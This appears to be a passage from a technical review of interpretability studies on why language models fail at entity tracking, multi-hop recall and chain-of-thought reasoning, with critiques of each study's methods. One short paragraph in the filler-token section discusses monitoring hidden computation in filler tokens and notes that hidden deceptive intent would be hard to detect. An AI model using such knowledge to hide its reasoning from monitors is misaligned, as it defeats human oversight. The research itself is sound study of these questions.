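| Test | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then ask about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
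| Remove a pill from one box, then ask about another box that also contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, put it in a different box, then ask about that box | 62% | 1% |

The pill test is the fairest. The hat test includes an odd instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain one, which might confuse a person too. Erasing the tag repaired 73% of CodeLlama's errors in the pill test and 66% in the hat test, but only 24% in the peach test, where the model also has to track which instruction came last. The larger model almost never made the peach error, so the shortcut does not affect all models equally.

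Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, examined how a model handles instructions to swap the contents of two boxes. They build on earlier evidence that a model marks an entity and its attribute with the same internal label, called a *binding ID*. Suppose Box R holds a rabbit, Box S holds a sock, and the prompt says to swap them. The model could relabel the objects immediately, or leave the labels unchanged and redirect the lookup when asked a question.

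Their patching experiments support redirection. Information about the sock reached the answer from its original mention, not through an updated representation of Box R. Patching the final position affected the answer more than patching the end of the swap instruction. These results agree with those from Tang and colleagues' probes, whose low scores could not by themselves rule out a hidden record of the boxes.

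In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads alone chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of heads controlled which box the model looked up. Shifting the binding ID in these heads' queries moved their strongest attention to the other box's statement 47% of the time, compared with 6% for a shift in a random direction. In two Llama models, shifting the queries had little effect and shifting the keys had a larger effect, so the details of this circuit do not generalize across model families.

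Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama combined its instructions in parallel, whereas the swap circuit works in stages. The tasks may explain the difference. An instruction to remove the jar names the object involved, whereas an instruction to swap two boxes doesn't mention what is in them. To answer a question about Box R, the model therefore needs a two-hop lookup, from R to S and then from S to the sock.

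If the redirection fails, the model should name the rabbit, which was originally in Box R. If the lookup goes to the wrong box, it should name that box's contents. If the same box were swapped repeatedly, each swap would presumably add one hop. Oh and Demberg used only one relevant swap and did not analyse errors, so these predictions remain untested.

### Finding the evidence and combining it

A wrong answer may mean that the model overlooked a relation, or that it found both relations but failed to join them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate the two by changing where the evidence appeared in the prompt. Each prompt contained 18 documents, divided into a beginning, middle and end of six each, and the model needed two of the documents to answer. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions from MuSiQue,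 which is based on Wikipedia, and NeoQA, which is about fictional news events.

On MuSiQue, accuracy varied by an average of 8.3 percentage points depending on which of the prompt's three parts contained the two documents. Changing the distance between the documents within one part changed accuracy by only 1.9 points, so long distances between facts were not the main problem.

Zhang and colleagues report that when the two documents are in different parts, accuracy falls to the level of the less visible one. They call this the *weakest link effect*. The figures they give show a smaller drop. If the model found each document independently, accuracy with split documents should be the geometric mean of its accuracies with both documents in one part or both in the other:

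| Model and location of the two documents | Both in the weaker part | Expected if independent | Observed when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, beginning and middle | 18.7% | 23.6% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, beginning and middle | 28.2% | 31.7% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, beginning and end | 27.6% | 31.4% | 29.1% |

In all three cases, splitting the documents hurt performance more than it would if each document's position had an independent effect. It hurt less than it would if performance depended only on the worst-placed document, so having one well-placed document still helped.

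The researchers then told the models which two documents contained the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were at the end of the prompt, and reduced the differences in accuracy between locations. The models had lost at most this much accuracy by overlooking evidence, because the instruction also cut the number of documents to consider from 18 to two, which may have made combining them easier.

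In Qwen2.5 7B, attention to the two documents rose after the instruction, mainly in the later layers. But the researchers measured this on 100 correctly answered questions, favouring those where the instruction had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The measurement can't show whether attention also rose where the instruction failed to help.

Pointing the models to the wrong documents reduced accuracy on MuSiQue but not on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a MuSiQue question the model needs the first document to identify what to look for in the second, while NeoQA questions often need two facts that the model can find separately. But NeoQA is also multiple-choice, and the answer options may have helped the models recover.

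They conclude that the failures are largely due to overlooked evidence. This reasonably explains the differences between locations but not most of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23% on MuSiQue with all 18 documents and 40% with only the two it needed. Strict marking explains part of the 60% it still failed, since the researchers estimate that accepting answers with different wording would add 8 to 15 points. Even so, the model failed at least 45% of the questions for some reason other than the irrelevant documents.

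Written reasoning largely kept the extra documents from hurting performance. When Qwen3 8B reasoned in writing first, it did at least as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed. On NeoQA, it wrote about six times as many tokens as without reasoning.

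## Failing to combine facts stored in the weights

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" from memory, a model has to identify John Lennon before it can retrieve Yoko Ono. The best-known explanation for failures on such questions is that the model identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have used this information to retrieve Ono.

### The timing account

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) developed this account by studying six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. It built on two earlier results. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found that models often represent the bridge entity internally, but found weaker evidence that the models then use it. Sakarvadia and colleagues (2023) corrected some failures by *memory injection*, which inserts a representation of the bridge entity into the computation. This method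 works only if the researcher already knows the bridge entity.

Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions where it had stored both facts but failed to combine them. They examined the hidden states at the end of "Imagine", where the model has just processed the full description of the bridge entity, and at the final "is", where it produces the answer. To read these states, they used *Patchscopes*, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. That prompt lists a few names with a short description of each, so a state that encodes John Lennon should lead the model to write about him.

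The average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32, show the idea:

| Event | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity first readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information first passes to the final position | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Right answer first readable at the final position | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model fails, the final position starts collecting information from "Imagine" about four layers before Lennon is readable there. By then, only the later layers can retrieve his wife's name. Each layer has its own weights, so a state that first encodes Lennon at layer 15 cannot use a fact stored in layer 10.

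The other six models fit this pattern less well. The bridge entity appeared later in failures in four of them, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in the other two. The early transfer of information may also be partly an artefact of how attention knockouts were counted. On correct answers, a knockout counted only if the model no longer gave the right answer, while on wrong answers any change in the text counted. The looser criterion will tend to detect effects at earlier layers.

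### Back-patching

If the model fails because it runs out of useful layers, running those layers again should help. *Back-patching* does this by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position of the same prompt. Suppose the state at "Imagine" first encodes Lennon at layer 15. The researcher saves that state, then reruns the prompt and inserts it at layer 5. Layers 6 to 15 now process a state that already encodes Lennon.

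Biran and colleagues found a back-patch that produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions when they patched the end of "Imagine", and for 36–62% at the final position. Patching the final position corrected more failures in all four Llama models, which suggests that more of their failures arise there.

Luck could inflate these rates, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Real patches are far from independent, so luck would repair fewer questions than this, but the study has no control that shows how many fewer. Likewise, the 100% success rate on questions the model already answered correctly shows only that at least one patch left each answer intact, not that back-patching is harmless.

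At the final position, the successful patches mostly moved states from upper layers to lower ones, as the timing account predicts. A better test would choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and try it on the other half, alongside patches from unrelated questions. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

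### The bridge entity as a rival answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) gives a different reason for the failures, which involves word order. It uses prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. The model's state at "mother" can't depend on "spouse", which comes later, so it is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", and in the upper layers it favours "Maria". In "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", the model has read both relations by the time it reaches "Mozart".

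Yu and colleagues tested which of three candidate answers Llama 2 7B ranked highest on 568 questions about people. The model ranked the right answer highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the person who fits only the second relation (here Mozart's wife, Constanze) in 5.3%.

To see where the bridge entity gained its advantage, they developed *logit flow*, which traces support for a word through individual neurons. For a neuron that adds a vector $v$ to the state $h$, its importance for the word $s$ is

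$$\text{importance}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the logit lens gives. If a neuron raises "Maria" from 10% to 12%, its importance is $\ln 1.2$, or 0.18. Neurons in early layers rarely favour an answer directly, so the method scores them by how strongly they activate the important neurons in later attention layers. Adding up the scores gives a map of layers and positions.

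In the failed cases, the position of the first relation, "mother", had much more influence. The final position copied from it at around layer 28, which left only layers 28 to 31 to get from Maria to Leopold. Those layers raised the probability of Leopold, but the copied state raised the probability of Maria more. This partly agrees with the timing account because the information arrives late, but here the late layers do hold some of the required knowledge.

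Biran and colleagues' data offer some support. In 33–65% of the cases where the models answered wrongly, Patchscopes could still decode the right answer at the final position. But Patchscopes runs the state through the model's layers again, so it may complete a lookup that the original run never finished.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, *back attention*, is a trained relative of back-patching. After an ordinary pass, an added attention step lets a low layer read the states of higher layers at any position:

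$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{low}} K_{\text{high}}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\text{high}} W_O$$

The queries come from the low layer, the keys and values from the higher layers, and $W_O$ is an output matrix. The model adds $B$ to the input of the low layer and runs forward again. On the Mozart question, the trained version of this step mainly carried states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the final position.

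Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% with back attention at layer 6, and three other models improved by 31 to 34 points. The baseline models had no training on the task, so the gains reflect both training and the second pass. A small experiment on adding two or three numbers is a fairer comparison because all the models were trained from scratch on the same data. A one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, a two-layer one 92.5%, and a one-layer one with back attention 93.8%. The second pass therefore helped about as much as a second layer, though in arithmetic rather than factual recall.

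### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Both explanations assume that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops that GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, and recorded the first layer at which each entity was readable. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at the final position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the position of the question's subject only at layer 5.6. If the model needed the bridge entity to find the answer, the bridge entity should have become readable first.

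The reversal was more common on longer chains:

| Hops | Llama 3 questions with both entities readable | Answer readable before the first bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many facts suggested by the words of the question, including facts about later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the answer from them. They attribute failures to early layers recalling too little about the later hops or to deeper layers not making the answer stand out. Consistent with this, later entities were harder to read in the questions the model failed. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens weak recall in the early layers.

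The measurements are open to doubt. At four hops, the table covers only 116 of the 275 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, because one or both entities were unreadable in the rest. In GPT-J, the four-hop answer became readable well after the first bridge entity on average (layer 9.5 versus 5.4). Patchscopes also tends to produce common names, such as countries, when it reads an early layer that encodes little. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded outputs that had little to do with the question. The reversal in Llama 3 remained, but under one filter the gap shrank to 0.2 layers.

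An answer that is readable early may have little influence on the output. To test this, the researchers added noise to the subject's representation, saved the damaged states and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, damaged states from the early layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than those at the subject, but in Llama 3 they reduced it much less. The reversal is therefore clear in Llama 3, while the evidence that early recall matters comes mainly from GPT-J.

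### How shortcuts inflate scores

An early answer could also come from a shortcut, such as the direct association between Scarlett Johansson and the United States mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues kept only questions where the model had also stored the fact needed for each hop, but a model can have all these facts stored and still use a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to exclude such cases. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also removed questions with names that give away the answer, such as those about the country of the University of Washington. During testing, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly with the subject deleted, and any answer that named the bridge entity first. The final dataset has 7,232 two-hop questions. Their measure,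 *latent composability*, is the share of the remaining questions that a model gets right when it knows both facts.

The best models did well with one kind of bridge entity and badly with another:

| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |

The overall scores are not very informative on their own, because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it could write out its reasoning, so it could usually combine the facts that way.

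Yang and colleagues also built a comparable set of questions without these precautions, and models scored about three times as high on it. In an older dataset from Press and colleagues, 85% of the questions had a subject and answer that appeared together in a single public training corpus.

Shortcuts can't explain every success, though. Yang and colleagues could check every training sequence in order for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, because its training data is public. Among 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training, they found 13 that it answered correctly at some point even though the subject and answer had never appeared together. One was about the national anthem of the country where a particular Philippine university is located. In 12 of the 13 cases, the model had learned both single facts first. It could therefore combine facts without a shortcut,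 but it rarely did.

The number of layers alone doesn't easily explain the gap between countries and years, because both kinds of question have two hops. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity less often when it was a year, so many of these failures may begin at the first hop. Patchscopes may also be worse at describing years than countries. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data.

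### Tests that would separate the explanations

The timing account explains why recycling a late state can repair an answer, but not why an answer would be readable before the bridge entity is. Competition from the bridge entity explains why models often answer with that entity. Broad recall explains shortcuts and early answers, but it is the hardest of these ideas to refute because it is consistent with the model following the chain on some questions and bypassing it on others.

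A researcher could use failed questions to distinguish late lookup from competition by removing the state's support for "Maria" in the last few layers and leaving everything else alone. If Leopold already ranked second, the model should now name him. If the second lookup never happened, the model should output some unrelated word. Yu and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their maps suggest the first outcome.

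Testing questions the model answers correctly could show whether it used the bridge entity. Replacing Lennon's representation with Paul McCartney's should change the answer to one of McCartney's wives if the model follows the chain, but the answer should stay the same if the model recalls Yoko Ono directly from "Imagine". SOCRATES does not yet include questions with three or four hops. Running this test on such questions would show whether early answers still occur when shortcuts are unlikely.

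### Newer models

Models have improved greatly since these studies. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 60% and 34% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions pass through a number, such as an age or an atomic number, so they are closer to the year questions that GPT-4o failed than to the country questions. Greenblatt used facts from ordinary training because models are much worse at combining facts learned by fine-tuning, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports.

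The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off the model's reasoning. He instead began its reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

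No model that Greenblatt tested did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions from memory. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 75% at four hops when the prompt contained repeated lookup tables, so its layers can support four lookups in a row. This suggests that the bottleneck is retrieving facts from the weights, although the tables are an easier test.

GPT-6 Astra has since gone further, but its accuracy fell as Subramani lengthened the question about Belgrade's airport. Astra answered correctly 70% of the time when the question started from the Danube, 62% when it started from Ulm, a city on the river, and 20% when it described Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so the last drop suggests that an extra hop can sharply reduce accuracy even when the fact it requires is easy. These rates come from 20 to 50 runs of each version of a single question.

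Astra is also ahead of the broader trend. Ward and colleagues estimated that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning doubles about once a year and would reach 7 minutes in 2028 and 25 minutes in 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that Astra can probably already complete tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way, with especially large gains on tasks that require sequential steps, including multi-hop lookup.

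Subramani suggests that looping is responsible for the improvement. This fits the timing account, since a second pass through the same layers would work much like back attention. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. Testing the looping explanation would require access to Astra's internal states, or a comparison with a similar model that doesn't loop.

### Room to compute in meaningless tokens

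Greenblatt's best scores relied on an odd trick. After each question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the model had to answer. Such *filler tokens* contain no information about the question, but they made a large difference:

| Model and question | Without filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
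| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites results showing that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. Greenblatt (2025) tested models on mathematics problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* and found the first measurable benefit in Claude 3 Opus. Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to about 51% on competition problems, whether the filler was numbers, dots or Latin placeholder text.

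Filler helps because each token has its own residual stream, which passes through every layer. An attention head can copy part of the question to a dot after it, an MLP can retrieve a fact there, and the final position can attend to the result. The model processes all these positions in a single pass, and none of the intermediate results appear in the text.

The model processes the extra positions in parallel. Information moves up one layer at each step, whichever position it passes through, so 300 filler tokens allow no more sequential steps than none. This is a problem for the simplest version of the timing account, because if Gemini 3 Pro failed three-hop questions by running out of layers, filler should not have nearly doubled its score. The model may have had enough layers but used them badly, and more positions may give it more chances to start the second lookup early.

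Repeating the question also lets the model process earlier words in light of later ones. In a second copy of "Mozart's mother's spouse", the word "mother" comes after a complete copy of the question, so the model's state at that word can take "spouse" into account. For the strongest Claude models Greenblatt tested, repeats and filler helped about equally, which suggests that the extra positions account for most of the gain. For GPT-5.2 on arithmetic, however, ten copies of the problem raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, while filler had no clear effect.

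Brauer and colleagues showed that models use what they compute at these positions. They paired sums such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" that had the same added number but different facts. They then copied the attention keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In sums of two facts with 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all 50.

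They also compared filler, in the form of 25 dots between question and answer, with written reasoning on short systems of equations. The intermediate values emerged across the dots in the same order of layers as without filler. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the view that filler spreads out a single pass and does not replace a chain of thought.

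It may be possible to monitor hidden work of this kind. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to list the words and numbers most readable at the filler positions, then asked a second language model what the first had been computing. The second model identified the right intermediate values in 82–94% of cases without seeing the question. Those values were numbers, cities and chemical elements, which the lens can pick out by name. An intention to deceive would be harder to find, because it may not correspond to any single word.

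## Errors during written chains of thought

When a model writes out its reasoning, it produces hundreds or thousands of tokens, each from its own pass through the layers, and a mistake in any of them could make the answer wrong. Lenses, patching and head ablation work best on one prediction at a time, so researchers first have to decide which token to examine.

### Finding the first error

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* divides the written answer into hops. For a problem $x$ with steps $r_1$ to $r_n$ and a final answer $y$, the probability of a fully correct response is

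$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n,y \mid x) = p(r_1 \mid x)\; p(r_2 \mid x, r_1) \cdots p(y \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so unlike the geometric model it doesn't assume that the steps are independent or equally likely to fail. Each factor is the chance of getting one hop right when all the earlier ones are right. The first error is the natural place to look because the model was working from correct text up to that point. Later errors are harder to interpret. If a model tracking a coin writes "tails" instead of "heads" at step 12, it will write the wrong side at step 13 even if it handles that step correctly.

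The first error matters only if the model uses what it has written. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Reasoning to Answer*, using three small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. They gave each model pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. After the model had reasoned and answered, they took its state at the token stating the conclusion of its reasoning in one run and patched it into the other run. In their main example, this moved the final answer up to about halfway towards the other option. The answer therefore depends on the written reasoning here, although the model only had to repeat a conclusion.

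An example in the same paper shows how an analysis can start after the actual error. A model had to simplify $4(3r^3 + 5r - 6) - 6(2r^3 - r^2 + 4r)$ into the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$, and its answer left out the constant, −24. Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to the statement "C is 0". They found a head that attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is 0, and concluded that the model had confused $C$ with the $r^3$ term. But the model had already written the total without the −24 before it made either remark. "C is 0" was correct for the expression it had written, so that head's attention can't explain how the constant disappeared.

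### A few kinds of mistake

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* used seven tasks in which the number of steps can grow while the method stays the same. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 mini, all with ordinary written steps and not the long, self-checking style of reasoning models. Solved examples in the prompt kept the format uniform, so the researchers could sort the errors in each task into five to nine types. One or two types dominated in every task. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

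| Task | Most common errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Track a coin through 50 events | Recalling the wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiply a 3-digit number by a 6-digit one | Using the wrong digit, or shifting a product by the wrong number of places | 96.3% |
| Join the last letters of 10 words | Adding a letter to the string incorrectly | 52.1% |
| Follow 30 folder changes in a program | Recalling the wrong operation, or miscalculating the depth | 56.4% |
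| Add and subtract 50 numbers | Recalling the wrong operation | 76.3% |
| Count the objects in a 30-item description | Recalling the wrong name | 96.2% |
| Count which of 20 students are busy at a given time | Recalling the wrong time, or misjudging whether it is in range | 100% |

Many of these are lookup errors, in which the model takes the wrong item from the prompt. The coin problem lists events such as "Then Ethan flips" and asks which side is up at the end. The names don't affect the coin, but a wrong name probably means that the model is copying from the wrong place in the list, so it may copy the wrong action too. Repeated events could contribute to this. In the paper's ten-event example, "Ethan flips" occurs three times, followed once by Matthew and once by Daniel. An attention head that attends to whatever followed the previous event would have two candidates. The study did not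 test this explanation.

As the number of hops grew, the dominant types of error accounted for most of the increase. Some of this is inevitable, because a 50-event problem gives the model 50 chances to recall a wrong name but only one to miscopy the final state. But it also gives 50 chances to recall a wrong action or update the coin wrongly, and those errors grew much less. The number of chances therefore doesn't fully explain why Qwen2.5's errors were concentrated on names.

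This doesn't hold for every model. In 72% of Llama 3's errors on the same coin problems, the model worked through the events but then failed to copy the final state into its answer.

### Right and wrong answers inside the same heads

The researchers studied how Qwen2.5 came to write wrong names by comparing ten positions where it did so with ten where it wrote the right name. They looked for two kinds of attention head. *Answer-writing heads* add the next word to the residual stream at the last position. *Processing heads* mostly act in earlier layers, at any position, and supply the information the answer-writing heads use.

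The score for an answer-writing head measures how much the logit lens reading of the written token $t$ depends on the head's output $a$:

$$s(a) = \frac{\text{lens}(h)[t] - \text{lens}(h - a)[t]}{\text{lens}(h)[t]}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream just after the attention heads of that layer have added their outputs. If the lens gives the token a probability of 10% with the head and 2% without it, the head scores 0.8. A few of Qwen2.5's 784 heads scored about 0.8, mainly in layers 20 to 26. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same for right and wrong names, whereas two random sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average.

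When the model wrote a wrong name, that name ranked 2.5 on average in the decoded output of two of these heads, and the right name ranked 4.3. The researchers conclude that correct and erroneous signals compete inside the model and that the erroneous one prevails. The ranks alone are weak evidence for this, because a head that copied a blend of names from the prompt would also rank the right name highly. Comparing the right name's rank with those of the other names in the same prompt would be more informative. The study's control doesn't rule out a blend, because it only repeated the search for answer-writing heads with random words from the vocabulary.

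The processing heads provide stronger evidence. The researchers ablated each head in turn and measured how this changed the probability of the name the model had written. Both right and wrong names depended on a group of *basic* heads in layers 0 and 3. Apart from these, the heads that supported right names hardly overlapped with those that supported wrong names. Ablating any one of four heads that supported wrong names raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. There is no reason to expect a general disruption to favour the right name over all the others. After the researchers repaired the errors this way, 14 of the 15 heads that contributed most to the right name were the same as when the model got it right unaided.

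When the best of 784 heads is chosen using ten errors, its success may be luck, so the researchers tested single heads on 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions from each of the coin and multiplication tasks. Switching off one head still tended to restore the right answer and mostly left correct predictions intact.

They call these *erroneous processing heads*, but the heads probably do more than cause mistakes. Of the eight they selected for Qwen2.5 across several tasks, five are in the first layer, where a head's only input is the tokens and their positions. Two of the eight are also basic heads on the coin task, where getting the names right depended on them, so a head whose output is harmful in one context can evidently be useful in another.

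Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing a pattern that precedes the error. The text before the first wrong token is still correct, and switching off a head changes that token. But the experiment doesn't show why the model fails at, say, the 31st event after handling the first 30. The researchers suggest that longer problems intensify the competition because the model has more items to search and more intermediate states to track. They did not measure whether the competition grows with the number of hops.

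### Switching heads off automatically

Repairing an error after the fact is easier than preventing it, because the researcher already knows where the error is. The study's automatic method, *test-time correction of reasoning*, has to decide when to intervene and which attention heads to switch off as the model writes. It intervenes when the entropy of the next-token prediction exceeds 0.3. A small language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, then picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method switches each one off separately and takes the majority vote of the three resulting predictions.

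In a second version, an oracle with access to the correct solution indicates exactly where each error is about to occur. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks:

| Model | Unaided | Automatic | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |

For Qwen2.5, the automatic method gains 6.8 points, about a third of the oracle version's 19.6. Much of the difference probably comes from errors that the automatic method fails to detect. On all seven tasks, the average entropy of Qwen2.5's wrong predictions was between 0.07 and 0.24, below the trigger threshold of 0.3. On the coin problems, it was 0.097. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities of 98% and 2%. The model may represent the right name internally, but its output often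 shows little uncertainty.

A lower trigger might catch more errors, since correct predictions averaged 0.035 or less, but it would also cause more false alarms over a long answer. Missed errors can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3's errors also averaged below 0.3 on every task, yet the automatic method achieved over half of the oracle's gain.

The oracle's result also overstates the effect of head removal alone, because any method that chose a different token when told the next one would be wrong would have some chance of improving the answer. The researchers tested a simple version of this without the oracle, by deleting the model's first choice and sampling again. It helped only slightly on the coin problems and did considerable harm on multiplication and the folder task. Choosing among the listed heads at random did worse than using the trained selector, with or without the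 oracle. The choice of head therefore matters, but the study doesn't show how much of the 19.6 points is due to it.

Qwen2.5 still failed 39% of the problems when the exact locations of the errors were known. Llama 3 scored zero on multiplication under every method, which would be expected if it had no working procedure that removing heads could restore.

The automatic method transfers to some extent. It improved Qwen2.5 by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two tasks that the selector was not trained on, and by 1.7 points on a set of longer word problems. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 itself on the right tokens at the error positions improved it by only 2.2 points on average. In a small reasoning model distilled from R1, switching off one head per task raised average accuracy on three tasks from 43.6% to 47.6% and made the answers 14% shorter. Qwen3 8B, which already scored 80.5%, gained only 1.6 points.

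### Losing contact with earlier steps

A different approach looks at the whole written answer and asks which earlier steps influenced each new one. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, introduced a measure called *Step-Saliency* for this purpose. It multiplies each attention weight by its effect on the prediction, averaged over the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$I_{t \leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| A^{(h)}_{t,k} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial A^{(h)}_{t,k}} \right|$$

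$A^{(h)}_{t,k}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $k$, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the negative log probability of the token that the model wrote at $t$. A large attention weight gets a low score if changing it would hardly affect the prediction. The method scales the scores for each token to sum to 1, then averages them over every pair of tokens between two reasoning steps. This gives a compact map of how strongly each step depends on earlier ones.

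Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions in open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In the shallow layers, wrong answers depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours, with little influence from the question or the early steps. They call this *Shallow Lock-in*. In the deep layers, the influence of the reasoning faded in all answers, but faster in the wrong ones. The final summary then depended mainly on itself and the last few steps, a pattern they call *Deep Decay*.

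Averaging over tokens could produce part of this difference. A step's influence on itself equals the share of influence that stays within the step, divided by the number of tokens in it. If 40% stays within the step, a 20-token step scores 0.02 and a 40-token step scores 0.01. Wrong answers with shorter steps and summaries would therefore score higher on this measure, even if the model used earlier text just as much.

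Their intervention, *StepFlow*, has two parts. In the bottom quarter of the layers, it sets a minimum share of attention, at most 15%, for the question while the model reasons and for the reasoning while the model writes its summary. With a 15% minimum, if a head gives 3% of its attention to the question, 90% to the reasoning so far and 7% to other tokens, StepFlow would raise the question's share to 15% and lower the reasoning's to 78%. In the top quarter of the layers, it adds a small multiple of the previous step's average value vector at the first token of each new step.

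StepFlow raised accuracy for every model on all six benchmarks, by 0.3 to 11.8 points. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 went from 54.9% to 66.7%. The same model gained only 1.9 points on the 2024 AIME. Each year has just 30 problems, so such differences are expected.

One corrected answer shows the type of error that StepFlow is meant to fix. The model had to maximise a sum of sines and cosines. It derived all four terms correctly but left out $36 \sin\theta$ when adding them, which gave a wrong maximum. With StepFlow, it kept the term and reached the right answer, 540. The researchers classified 72% of the AIME problems that StepFlow corrected as involving a lost intermediate result or a forgotten premise, and only 10–14% as involving a mistaken approach.

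Another of the paper's examples, a question about planetary temperatures, is less convincing. The ordinary run and the StepFlow run derive the same correct expression, equal to about 0.83, but the StepFlow run then picks the option listed as 0.75, which the paper marks as correct. This may be a labelling error, but the example as printed doesn't show StepFlow correcting a mistake.

StepFlow's gains don't establish that the two patterns caused the errors, and Xu and colleagues describe the link as suggestive. StepFlow's changes match those patterns only loosely. In the shallow layers, it shifts attention towards the question but doesn't favour early reasoning steps over the current one. In the deep layers, it carries forward only the previous step, although the wrong answers had lost the connection to much earlier steps.

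A control with randomly placed step boundaries gives better evidence that StepFlow is more than a general disturbance. On graduate-level science questions, the control kept only 17–31% of the gain, depending on the model. The researchers also found that acting on a quarter of the layers at each end worked better than acting on a third or a half. They did not report a test in which the two parts swapped layers. If the swapped version worked equally well, the distinction between shallow and deep failures would lose most of its support.

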